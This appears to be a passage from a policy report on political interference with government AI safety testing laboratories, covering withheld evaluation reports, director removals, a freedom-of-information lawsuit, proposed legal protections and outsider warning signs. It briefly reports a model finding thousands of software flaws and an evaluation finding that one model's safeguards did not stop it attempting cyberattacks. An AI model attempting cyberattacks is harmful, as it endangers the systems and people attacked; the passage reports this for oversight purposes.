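The officials who stopped the American reports had reason to worry, because a detailed report on how a model finds and uses software flaws could help attackers before anyone repairs them. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, according to The Next Web.

Delaying publication is usually enough for flaws that someone can repair. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a problem before they publish the details, and a laboratory could do the same for a jailbreak. A delay does not help with a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are already public, so the laboratory may have to keep the method secret permanently.

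Even a finding published without details can sometimes help an attacker. When AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, they warned defenders but also told criminals which model to try. Publishing still seems right, because a criminal could have learned the same thing by trying the model, while a hospital's IT staff might never have tested it. Publishing is harder to justify when the finding concerns a rare biological skill, because most criminals could not tell whether a model had it. The laboratory might then publish only that the model had crossed a danger threshold and what the developer did about it.

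There is much less reason to keep the rules of testing secret. The ARI coalition accepts that the government may withhold parts of its framework for security or confidentiality, but wants it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. Test questions and exact thresholds could then stay secret, but a company would still know which agency decides, how long a decision takes and how to object.

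In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democrats asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how a company could present evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts could help with the tests. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would lead customers to choose Chinese models, weakening both security and business. This is plausible, but their main evidence is that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June export order, a rise that could have had other causes.

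The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported on the lawsuit in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, including the allegation that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

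The refusal makes the allegation difficult to disprove, though it is not evidence of corruption. It also suggests that freedom-of-information law is a poor substitute for a duty to publish, because an outsider has to know what to ask for, pay lawyers and wait. Meanwhile, companies continue to release models under rules the public has never seen.

### Which protections would have worked?

Burns would have been much harder to remove if the director had a fixed four-year term and the government could dismiss the director only for misconduct or neglect. The term would have to begin when the director is selected, since the Commerce Department says it changed its mind during onboarding. A fixed term would also have ruled out a deliberately temporary appointment like Fall's. But it can't stop a director from resigning, so the law should name a senior scientist at the laboratory to take over until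 the government finds a successor. An American president might challenge the limits on dismissal in court.

**Multi-year funding** would have prevented very little, because the government did not need to cut the centre's budget to silence it. It would have weakened the argument that the centre must move closer to the president to get money. It is still worth having, because it would help the laboratory recruit and protect its budget in a year when its findings annoy the legislature.

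**A publication schedule with narrow redactions.** This protection would have dealt with the June order. The law would require a report within 60 days of a model's release. Officials could remove classified facts, usable attack instructions and trade secrets, but would have to mark each gap and give the reason. A named official could withhold a whole report only by signing an order that expired after 90 days, and the responsible committees in Congress would still receive the full text. Under this law, Cairncross could have delayed a report on Mythos, but could not have stopped every report with one open-ended order. An administration could still abuse classification, but it would have to withhold reports one at a time, and the committees could read each one.

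A small outside panel of scientists with security clearance could read the full reports and state publicly whether the published versions were fair summaries. This would be the best protection against altered or softened findings, which critics fear most. In the American case, the panel could have asked why the results on Chinese propaganda had disappeared and told Congress that finished reports were awaiting release, but it could not have kept Burns or Fall in the job. The reviewers would also need to be independent of developers. METR, which is reviewing AISI's July incident, knows the subject well but relies on the same companies for access to models.

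The Federation of American Scientists wants to separate those who set standards from those who verify them. FFRDCs would check models against the National Security Agency's standards, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way. An extra assessor takes time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because these centres already have government contracts.

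A strict version of this rule would have blocked the October plan if Cairncross's office helps set the standards for the framework under which the centre tests. It would also have given a second organisation the results. However, the Defense Department sponsors the assessors and could order them to keep quiet too. The proposal would be better at catching technical mistakes than at withstanding pressure from a president.

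Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The House bill to establish the centre in law would require a study of moving it out of NIST. A move might help with pressure from industry, but it would probably have changed little in 2026, when the pressure came largely from the White House, which has power over all of these departments.

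### Warning signs an outsider can check

None of these signs proves interference, but several together should make a reader doubt that the laboratory can speak freely:

- The laboratory has had no permanent director for more than six months, or a director left early and the official explanation conflicts with press reports.
- It announces how many models it has tested, but publishes only a few results and no list of those it withheld.
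- Pages about agreements or findings disappear from its website without a notice. Internet archives often keep copies for comparison.
- Its critical reports cover foreign models and hardly ever domestic ones.
- A subject that it used to test, such as censorship, drops out of its newer reports without explanation.
- Developers' system cards regularly credit other testers with finding faults, but never this laboratory.
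- The officials who decide whether to restrict a model also supervise the people who test it.
- It does not publish its rules on shares, former employers and developers' rights to change a draft.
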